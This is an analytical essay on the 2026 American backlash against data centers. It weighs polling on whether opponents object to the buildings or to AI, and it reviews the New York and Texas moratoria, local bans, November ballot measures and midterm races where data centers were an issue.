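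People who study the backlash disagree about whether opponents more typically object to the buildings or to AI. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute says people who evaluate a data center proposal are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". The blogger Andy Masley thinks the backlash is about data centers and the claims people believe about them. He worries about the dangers of AI himself, but admits that his conclusion is convenient for him.

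### Data centers compared with other unwanted neighbors

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes the experiment on which the institute based its view. The institute randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center. Gallup had found the same preference for nuclear plants in March.

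The researchers chose facilities that share only some features with data centers. Warehouses are also associated with a large technology company, Amazon, but they use fewer resources and employ more people. Nuclear plants are hazardous but have no such association. Landfills take up land but are obviously necessary.

Respondents also rated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for local benefits but almost level with nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. A third of the people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always positively. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that 15% were skeptical. Respondents thought data center developers were the most likely of the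 four builders to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead.

Because people were randomly assigned a facility to evaluate, the differences probably came from the facilities, not from who evaluated each one. But the experiment can't identify which feature of a data center people disliked, because it didn't vary the features separately. Data centers run AI, but they also use far more electricity than warehouses and create fewer permanent jobs. Each group had only about 200 people, so a gap between two facilities would need to be about 10 points to be clearly more than chance.

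Some results suggest that people objected to the buildings. Warehouses were popular despite their association with Amazon, so a link to a large technology company is not enough to make a building unwelcome. Cole also found that people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on what they expected it to do for their town, and she calls the low local benefits of data centers a key pattern behind NIMBYism. The title of her brief is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. The low rating of developers is better evidence for distrust, though people can distrust a developer without having an opinion about AI.

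### The same kind of building with a different purpose

A more direct test is to keep the building the same and change its purpose. Public First came close in its August 2026 survey of 2,007 adults for ITIF, which asked whether the United States should build more of several things.

| What to build more of | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
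| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support was 20 points lower for data centers that train AI models than for those used for banking and streaming. The difference was 26 points among people planning to vote Democratic and 13 among those planning to vote Republican. Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, concluded that the opposition came partly from growing concern about AI in general.

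Masley offers another explanation for results like this. The very large new data centers are mostly for AI, so people may take "AI" to mean a bigger building that uses more power and water. The result for AI offices suggests that this is not the full explanation. Offices don't need unusual amounts of water or power, but AI offices had net support of only 5 points, compared with 10 for an ordinary office complex. The gap is small, but the question about ordinary offices was about the respondent's own community, where people are usually less supportive of new buildings.

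ITIF wants more data centers and would presumably prefer the public to like AI, so its sponsors are no reason to discount the finding. The larger limitation is that only the survey's national questions specified what the data centers would be used for. Among the same respondents, net support for a new data center in their own community, with no purpose specified, was −20, much lower than for building more AI data centers somewhere in the country.

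Change Research tested whether mentioning AI affects opposition to data centers. In its survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, one version of the question said that data centers power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", while the other said only that they store information and process data. Mentioning AI made almost no difference to local opposition and raised national opposition by 4 points, about the margin of error.

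This is good evidence that pollsters are not creating the opposition by mentioning AI, but weaker evidence that AI doesn't matter, because many people who read the second version probably thought of AI anyway. If only the quarter of adults who had heard nothing about data centers learned something from the mention of AI, and it made them 16 points more likely to object, the overall result would move by 4 points, which a survey of this size could easily miss. ITIF's questions are more informative here because banking and streaming give people a specific alternative to AI.

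A third poll probably doesn't show a much larger effect, although its figures appear to. Davis wrote in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* that 49% of Republicans supported a data center in their community but only 24% supported one for AI, citing a February 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters by the polling firm Echelon Insights. The second question asked whether learning that a data center would train AI models made people more or less likely to support it. The 24% therefore leaves out Republicans who would support the project either way, so the two figures do not show a drop in support. Stack Infrastructure, a data center developer, helps pay for Davis's column.

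### What happens when AI comes with rules

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that researches advanced AI and polls the public about it, changed the rules instead of the purpose. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10–11, 2026. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports the results:

| A data center in the voter's community | Allow it | Keep it out | Neither |
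|---|---|---|---|
| With no AI-specific rules | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| With AI safety guardrails | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The rules would not make the building quieter or reduce its power use, but opposition fell by 19 points, or a third. This is some of the strongest evidence that AI itself is part of what people object to. The 57% opposition without rules is close to what other pollsters found that month, so mentioning the lack of rules probably didn't inflate it much.

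The other two-thirds of the opposition remained. Some of those voters may have objected to the building itself, and others may have doubted that the rules would work. Support with safeguards was 47%, which is less than the "majority support" the institute describes. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a different question, in which voters preferred a data center with guardrails to one without by 74% to 6%. A voter who wanted no data center at all could still choose the one with guardrails.

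A promise unrelated to AI might have worked just as well. Echelon Insights asked about commitments to pay for grid upgrades, replenish water, train local workers and forgo tax breaks, and about half or more of most groups responded favorably. In October, Chalfant reported that promises on electricity costs and the local environment reduced support for moratoriums. Koyama and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people's acceptance of data centers depends on local costs and benefits. To measure the effect of AI rules themselves, the AI Policy Institute would have needed to offer a comparable group of voters an equally generous promise on another subject.

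### The reasons people give

Surveys that ask people for their reasons produce very different answers depending on whether AI is on the list. In May 2026 the survey company Verasight paid for its own poll of 1,000 adults, who could choose as many considerations as they liked. According to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), they would think about:

- higher energy or water prices (59%);
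- negative environmental effects, such as pollution (50%);
- job losses from AI or automation (44%);
- AI changing society for the worse (37%);
- more local jobs (27%);
- more local tax revenue (27%);
- AI changing society for the better (14%).

Some people chose both of the negative answers about AI, so the share who chose at least one is between 44% and 80%. Even the lower figure is substantial. But some people may have checked concerns they wouldn't have thought of without the list, and the question doesn't measure which concern would decide their vote.

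Gallup instead asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 50% mentioned local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% their living costs and 16% pollution. Only 14% expressed general negative views of AI. Masley points out that another 13% raised specific concerns about AI and that the two groups may overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

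In its June survey, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people to rate how much five factors had influenced their view of data centers: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of opponents had considered all five, so at least that many gave AI some weight. But when the institute asked an open question, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

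A poll that lists possible reasons can remind people of worries that matter little to them, while an open question favors whatever they have heard most about. Someone uneasy about AI may also cite water use because it seems a more respectable reason to give a stranger. This is hard to rule out, but the polls don't provide enough evidence to assume that most people are hiding their real reason.

People in other surveys also worried most about practical effects. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that electricity use was the biggest concern in a Caltech survey. Navigator Research, which conducts polls and publishes advice on political messages, found that 44% of Americans worried most about energy use and utility costs and 38% about water. Secrecy and a lack of local say were chosen by 24%.

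### Quality of life in the Harvard survey

Researchers can also infer people's reasons from their other beliefs. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they expected a large local data center to affect quality of life, jobs, growth, pollution and electricity prices. Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard then used a regression to estimate how strongly each belief was associated with support among people whose other answers were similar. The Salata Institute reports that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, and that the rest were about equally important.

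This supports the view that people judge a data center by what it would do to their community. But a regression on beliefs can't establish which came first, and people may say a data center would make life worse because they already dislike it. Asking about "quality of life" is also close to asking whether people want the data center at all, because the term can cover noise, traffic, pollution and jobs, and perhaps a general dislike of living next to AI.

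None of the five beliefs in the regression was about AI. The result therefore shows that quality of life predicted support better than electricity prices did, but not that it mattered more than AI.

The survey's age is another problem. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored a nearly neutral 0.51, below warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). Nearly two-thirds of respondents expected data centers to bring long-term jobs. The Salata Institute concluded that data centers were not uniquely controversial, but by August 2026 they were the least popular of the ten kinds of development in ITIF's poll.

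In Heatmap's surveys, nearly three-quarters of the year's rise in opposition came after February 2026. The Harvard survey has no data on why people changed their minds after it ended, and those who turned against data centers in the spring may have had different reasons from earlier opponents.

### Opposition rose faster than dislike of AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people about both data centers and AI in the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the surveys, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be statistically significant. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds.

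If growing dislike of AI had caused the rise in opposition to data centers, more people should have become pessimistic about AI over the same period, but Annenberg found no sign of that. Many people were already pessimistic, though. Of the 13 areas of life Annenberg asked about, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help than to harm.

How much people used AI made little difference to their views on data centers. Nonusers were much more pessimistic about AI than heavy users, even after Annenberg accounted for party, age, education and other traits, but they were only slightly more opposed to local data centers. People's AI use at the start also did not predict whether they opposed data centers later.

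Navigator found that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of AI rose from 41% to 51% between December 2025 and September 2026, while the favorable share fell from 49% to 42%. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to a local data center rose from 32% to 58% over the same nine months.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. People can come to dislike AI without changing their forecast of its effect on the country over ten years. Some of the change Navigator found may also have happened before Annenberg's first survey. But even if everyone behind the 10-point rise in unfavorable views of AI that Navigator found also turned against data centers, they would account for only 10 points of the 26-point rise in opposition.

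Beliefs about the buildings changed more. In the Pew surveys that Kennedy reported, the share of adults who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose by 15 points in about six months. News about water and power may have turned people against data centers. People who had already turned against them could also have become more willing to believe they were harmful.

### Old distrust and a new target

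Both explanations can be right if people already distrusted AI or technology companies and only recently found a way to act on it. Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech’s trust deficit* (2026) says that Americans used technology companies' products for twenty years without trusting them, and that a data center was "the first thing they could vote on". Garimella (2026) similarly argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that ordinary people had no way to block social media, but have some control over the land, zoning and permits that companies now need.

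On this account, views of AI could stay the same while opposition to data centers grew. If 55% of people who were pessimistic about AI opposed a local data center in the spring, along with 45% of everyone else, the total would match the 49% Annenberg found. If only the pessimists then changed their minds, 86% of them would have had to be opposed by summer to bring the total to 61%.

This is possible, but it would have left the pessimists 41 points more opposed to data centers than everyone else. Nonusers of AI should then have been about 10 points more opposed than heavy users, but they were only 4 points more opposed. Sampling error could explain the smaller gap, but the result fits better with a rise in opposition among people of all views about AI.

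Masley doubts that people oppose data centers to punish technology companies. He cites a poll in which 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft, 8% of Amazon and 22% of Meta. He argues that if people opposed data centers mainly to hurt these companies, they would dislike the companies about as much as the buildings, and they would oppose Amazon's warehouses too.

That is a good argument against simple revenge but a weaker one against distrust, because a person can like Google's search engine and still doubt the company's promises to a town about its water. Garimella cites reporting that residents refused to believe companies' promises about cooling, jobs and taxes, and grew more suspicious when offered money.

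Garimella and Masley both think many of the common complaints are factually weak. Garimella infers that the anger must come from somewhere else, while Masley thinks people sincerely believe the complaints because they have seen years of alarming news coverage. Masley's inference is safer, since people often act on mistaken beliefs. Their shared premise is only partly right, because Garimella relies on electricity prices through 2024, before customers in the PJM region began paying higher capacity charges.

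Distrust of AI might instead make people less willing to give a project the benefit of the doubt, so that they find complaints about water and bills more persuasive even if AI isn't their main objection. Masley allows for this, suggesting that people's opinions of AI are too mixed for them to bother checking whether the bad things they hear about data centers are true. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the evidence, although no survey has tested it directly.

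Three of the results also give similar rough estimates of how much AI matters to opponents. In Gallup's poll, between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. In ITIF's poll, 33% opposed data centers for AI training and 24% opposed those for banking and streaming, so about a quarter of the opposition depended on the purpose. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, AI safeguards reduced opposition by a third. These figures measure different things, and each could be too high or too low, but all three suggest that AI is an important reason for a minority of opponents.

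The distinction between the buildings and AI may not mean much to some protesters. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) observes that it is often unclear which technology people are protesting. Posters at anti-AI protests have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Someone who sees all of these as one threat could not easily say whether the building or the AI bothers them more.

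### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would vary the purpose of a data center and its local effects separately. Researchers would describe a building of the same size to everyone and randomly assign two details. The first is whether it runs AI models or stores bank records and videos. The second is whether it would raise bills and use scarce water, or pay for its own power and use almost no water. The two explanations predict different results:

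| Data center described | Opposition if people object to the building | Opposition if people object to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and video, heavy local burden | High | Low |
| Banking and video, light local burden | Low | Low |
| AI, heavy local burden | High | High |
| AI, light local burden | Low | High |

Stating each data center's size and power use would address Masley's concern that people assume AI data centers are larger. Researchers should also ask whether respondents believe the description. If distrust of AI makes people doubt a company's promises, describing lighter burdens should reduce opposition to the banking data center more than to the AI one.

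With 4,000 respondents, the researchers could measure the average effect of each detail to within about 3 points. They could measure the difference in how much promises help the two kinds of data center only to within about 6 points, so they would need a larger sample if they expected that difference to be small.

The Telus project in Vancouver is a real example of the case in the last row, but nobody proposed a similar building there for banking, so there is nothing to compare it with. Some residents also doubted the company's promises.

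The experiment would show what people object to now, but explaining why opposition rose in 2026 requires interviewing the same people before and after the rise. If existing distrust of AI caused it, opposition should have risen faster among people who were already pessimistic about AI than among everyone else. If news about data centers' effects on water and bills caused it, opposition should have risen most among people who came to believe data centers were harmful in those ways, whatever they thought of AI beforehand. Annenberg could check the first prediction if it asked the same people in both spring and summer.

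## What the opposition changed in law, projects and elections

Officials, developers and candidates had to respond to the opposition without knowing whether people objected mainly to the buildings or to AI. By mid-November 2026, New York had paused some state permits, Texas had imposed a freeze and partly lifted it, and voters had opposed data centers in 46 of the 47 ballot measures decided so far that year. The effect on construction is harder to measure, because developers were also short of power and equipment.

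### New York's one-year pause

The New York Legislature passed its data center moratorium bill on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had said in May that data centers were "a local decision for municipalities". On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62 instead of the bill. The order pauses some state environmental permits for up to a year. Her press release, which WebWire reprinted as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, called the order the first such moratorium in the nation.

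The order is narrower than the bill in most respects. The table follows the comparison in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers.

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center affected by the pause | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Projects that can continue | Those already under construction | Those whose state permit applications were already complete |
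| Exempt facilities | Mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | The same |
| Status | Unsigned in early November | In force since July 14 |

The bill would cover the average American data center of 2025, which was 40 megawatts, but the order would not. The order is stricter in one way, because it can delay a project that has already broken ground if the state had not yet accepted its permit application as complete.

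Hochul's order applies only to permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. Towns can still approve data centers, and a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department can go ahead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that the order was not the blanket ban some headlines suggested.

During the pause, state officials have to study the effects of data centers on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. By February 12, 2027, they also have to publish a proposal for connecting large users to the grid. Regulators are considering whether data centers should pay for grid upgrades in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a project fails. Rules like these could affect more projects than the pause, since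 they would continue after it ends.

Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the legislature's bill when she won re-election in November. The climate coalition NY Renews urged her in *Gov Hochul* (2026) to sign it before the end of the year. Lawyers at Hodgson Russ had written in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would probably veto it.

### The Texas freeze

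On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered the state utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit all data centers seeking a connection. Approvals would stop until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called on him to halt data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions.

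The audit was to cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with 200 gigawatts of future demand, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). That is more than twice the Texas grid's record demand and about five times the demand in Zhou and colleagues' model of the state in 2030. Many of these projects would never have opened anyway, because a developer can request power at several sites and build at only one. An audit can therefore remove a lot of demand from the forecast without stopping any construction.

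ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects before Abbott's order. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that many other projects were not covered. Cobler's *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (2026) reported that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy experts questioned how much it would slow growth.

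On September 21, Abbott widened the freeze by telling the state's environmental regulator to pause all data center permits until ERCOT and two state agencies had gathered the information they needed (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. By November 18 the regulator was reviewing permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*), so that part of the freeze lasted less than two months. ERCOT had been aiming to finish its audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

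### Vetoes and local restrictions

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307, a bill that could have given the state a moratorium before New York. She said she would support a pause only if it exempted a data center already under contract, according to Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*. Maine may soon reconsider a moratorium, because Hannah Pingree, who won the election to succeed Mills, has called for a pause in construction.

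Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a bill on May 28 that would have protected residents from the financial and environmental effects of large AI data centers. The House voted 83–52 to override the veto the next day, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. James (2026), a Democratic legislator who supported the bill, says in *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* that Republicans who had backed it switched sides after the veto.

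After the Maine veto, many opponents turned to local governments, where they have had more success. Heatmap counts more than 530 counties and towns that restrict or ban data centers. That is a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, but most of the others have probably never received a proposal. The count includes temporary bans on new projects, such as the 18-month moratorium in Montgomery County, Maryland, as well as limits on noise or building height, which might only change a project's design.

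States can also discourage construction without halting it. In early June, Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois said he would pause tax breaks for data centers, which would raise the cost of building there, and ask lawmakers for new rules on water, energy and nondisclosure agreements.

### Support for a national halt

In its May survey, Heatmap also asked about a national moratorium on new data centers. Most Democrats, independents and Republicans supported one:

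| Voters | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Independents | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Republicans | 55% | 28% | 17% |

Voters were just as likely to support a halt in their own state, and support for a moratorium was almost 10 points higher among rural voters than among others. Congress was much further from agreement, since only Democrats had backed the House version of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill by early September.

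The question did not include the bill's conditions on AI safety and workers' share of the gains. Some Republicans who want construction to stop might oppose those conditions. In the same month, Milltown Partners found somewhat lower support for a moratorium, at 49%.

### How researchers count blocked projects

Data Center Watch, run by the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 5% of the more than 1,500 data centers Pew listed as planned in February, although the two lists may define a project differently.

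Researchers typically make a count like this by searching local news, council records, court filings and opponents' pages for disputed projects. They label each project as blocked or delayed and add up the investments developers announced. Each step involves a judgment that can change the total.

The $130 billion figure is especially uncertain. A developer may announce the cost of a campus that would take ten years to build, including phases it has no firm plan or financing for. A few very large projects can therefore account for much of the total. Companies can also spend most of the money elsewhere, so they haven't lost $130 billion.

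A delayed project may still open. In Data Center Watch's first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the split was similar in early 2026, less than $40 billion of the $130 billion was blocked. A project disputed for a year could also appear in several quarterly counts, so adding them would overstate the total.

A project correctly counted as blocked on the day of a decision may need a different label later. The developer of Project Blue kept working on it after Tucson's council rejected it, and Westbank planned to continue in Vancouver after Telus left.

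It can also be hard to tell why a project stopped, as with Telus's withdrawal. A company may blame protesters when it has run out of money or can't get power, or cite its business strategy when it has given in to protesters.

### Protest compared with shortages of power

Caltech researchers judged in February 2026 that grid connections and equipment shortages were a greater risk to data center construction than public opposition. They wrote before the steepest rise in opposition that spring, but good evidence still supports their view. Developers were waiting for gas turbines and transformers, and the grid operator PJM could not buy enough capacity to cover its forecast demand. By May, New York's queue held requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data center power, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025.

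A project can open only when its slowest step is finished. Suppose a developer needs four years to get a grid connection and one year to get local approval, and can work on both at once. If protests double the approval time, Data Center Watch could fairly call the project delayed, but the data center would still open after four years. If the council refuses permission, the data center can't be built at that site, even with a grid connection.

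A town can keep a data center out, but the developer may build it in the next county. A transformer shortage affects projects everywhere, so it does more to limit the industry's total construction. Protest would start to limit the national total if so many places refused that developers could not find enough sites with available power.

Opposition and grid delays also affect each other. Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection, which gives neighbors another reason to object. Abbott's freeze in Texas delayed grid connections, so a developer there might have blamed the grid for a delay that began with a political decision.

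Uncertainty about demand can hold up power plants too. Peter Gardett, chief executive of the energy research firm Noreva, told Heatmap in June that several large energy projects in the PJM region looked fully financed but were "in cold storage" while their backers waited to learn how PJM would treat data centers. If those plants are delayed for long, the power shortage will last longer.

### The ballot measures

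Voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 local data center measures decided on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

The measures did not all have the same effect. The third and fourth rows below come from subtracting Bonatesta's other figures.

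| Result on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
| Voters approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Voters approved another limit or a statement of opposition | 10 |
| Voters favored limits by rejecting a measure | 13 |
| Voters rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

Only 17 of the 41 votes produced a ban. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), written for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, gives higher figures. It describes 47 "data center moratoriums" and says that 44 passed. Ballotpedia also counts 47, but its total covers the whole year to November 13 and includes measures that voters rejected because they would have helped developers.

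In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) reported for Newsweek that more than half of the November measures (21) were in Ohio and another seven were in Illinois. The Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Trapnell lists five other Ohio communities that approved outright bans, but Bonatesta counts three full bans in the state, so they seem to define a full ban differently.

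Slade and colleagues report that 77% of the 265,967 votes on these measures favored restrictions. This is close to the 75% opposition in Heatmap's August poll, and these voters were making a real decision rather than answering a hypothetical question. But the average measure drew fewer than 6,000 votes, and residents are most likely to force a vote where opponents are already organized. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the country than about the communities that voted, where they are strong evidence of what people wanted.

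Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two votes for December 1 on bonds of up to $55 billion in total for a data center, after residents submitted 425 signatures for each. Neither was a direct vote on whether the company could build, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on December 8.

### Candidates for state and federal office

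Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. It also reports that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

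The spending shows what campaigns expected to work, and the promises show what the winners may now try to do, but neither measures how many votes the issue changed. Politico asked voters in October about candidates and data centers, but a poll question draws attention to one issue, while voters in an election weigh it against prices, the president and everything else.

Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory. Everywhere he went, ranchers had told him they were worried about water. He may be right about his own race, but Democrats also won Texas offices that have less to do with water.

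Two defeats suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on data centers. Abbott lost three months after freezing approvals. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor, lost after calling for a moratorium. Both might have done worse if they had supported the industry.

In Wisconsin, David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, at first opposed a moratorium on data centers. He changed his mind after his Republican opponent attacked that position, and he went on to win. The pressure clearly changed what the next governor had promised, but voters who disliked data centers could not easily choose between the two candidates on that issue.

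Newsweek rated members of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI "booster", and its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that boosters were the incumbents most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, 13 (87%) were boosters. The article puts the share at 60% for the five defeated Republican senators, but only two of them (40%) had booster scores. Newsweek also counted Darline Graham of South Carolina because she had received the most in donations from AI supporters.

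These figures would support the claim only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 87% of all House Republicans running were boosters, the losers would have been typical of their party. Newsweek rated Republicans much more favorable to data centers than Democrats, with averages of 3.64 and 1.97 out of 5 respectively, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed many supporters of the industry.

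Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads and won. Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted of Ohio "the face of data centers" and beat him. Both candidates made data centers a central issue and won in Republican-leaning states, but their ads also connected the issue to the cost of living and to Trump.

The race most closely tied to electricity bills was for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates rates. Democrats had won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when data centers' effect on bills was a major issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that Democrats won a third seat in November and took control. The new majority can directly decide what share of the cost of new power plants is paid by data centers.

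Ruddock acknowledges that a statewide victory rarely depends on one issue. She also reports that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, and its affiliates spent millions on the midterms with little success. But some of the candidates they supported might have lost regardless of the spending.

### What the winners can do, and how investors reacted

Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races the Associated Press had called by November 6 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Besides Pingree in Maine, the 12 include Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, two of the busiest states for data center construction.

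The winners may weaken their promises once they take office. After the election, Crowley said he was discussing rules on disclosure, community support and energy costs, all of which would let construction continue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry expected winners to try to keep their promises, and warned that towns could lose tax revenue. Trump can veto any national moratorium the new Congress passes.

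OpenAI published new commitments on November 5 to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds." A company with many projects has a reason to want predictable rules, even strict ones, if the alternative is a separate dispute in every county.

The Nasdaq, an index with many technology stocks, fell the same day. ABC News reported that the election of data center skeptics had added to the challenges for stock markets, which had been lifted by the AI boom. The timing alone does not show how much the election contributed to the fall. Gardett said in June, well before the vote, that some large investors were taking opposition to data centers "very seriously" as a risk to their money.
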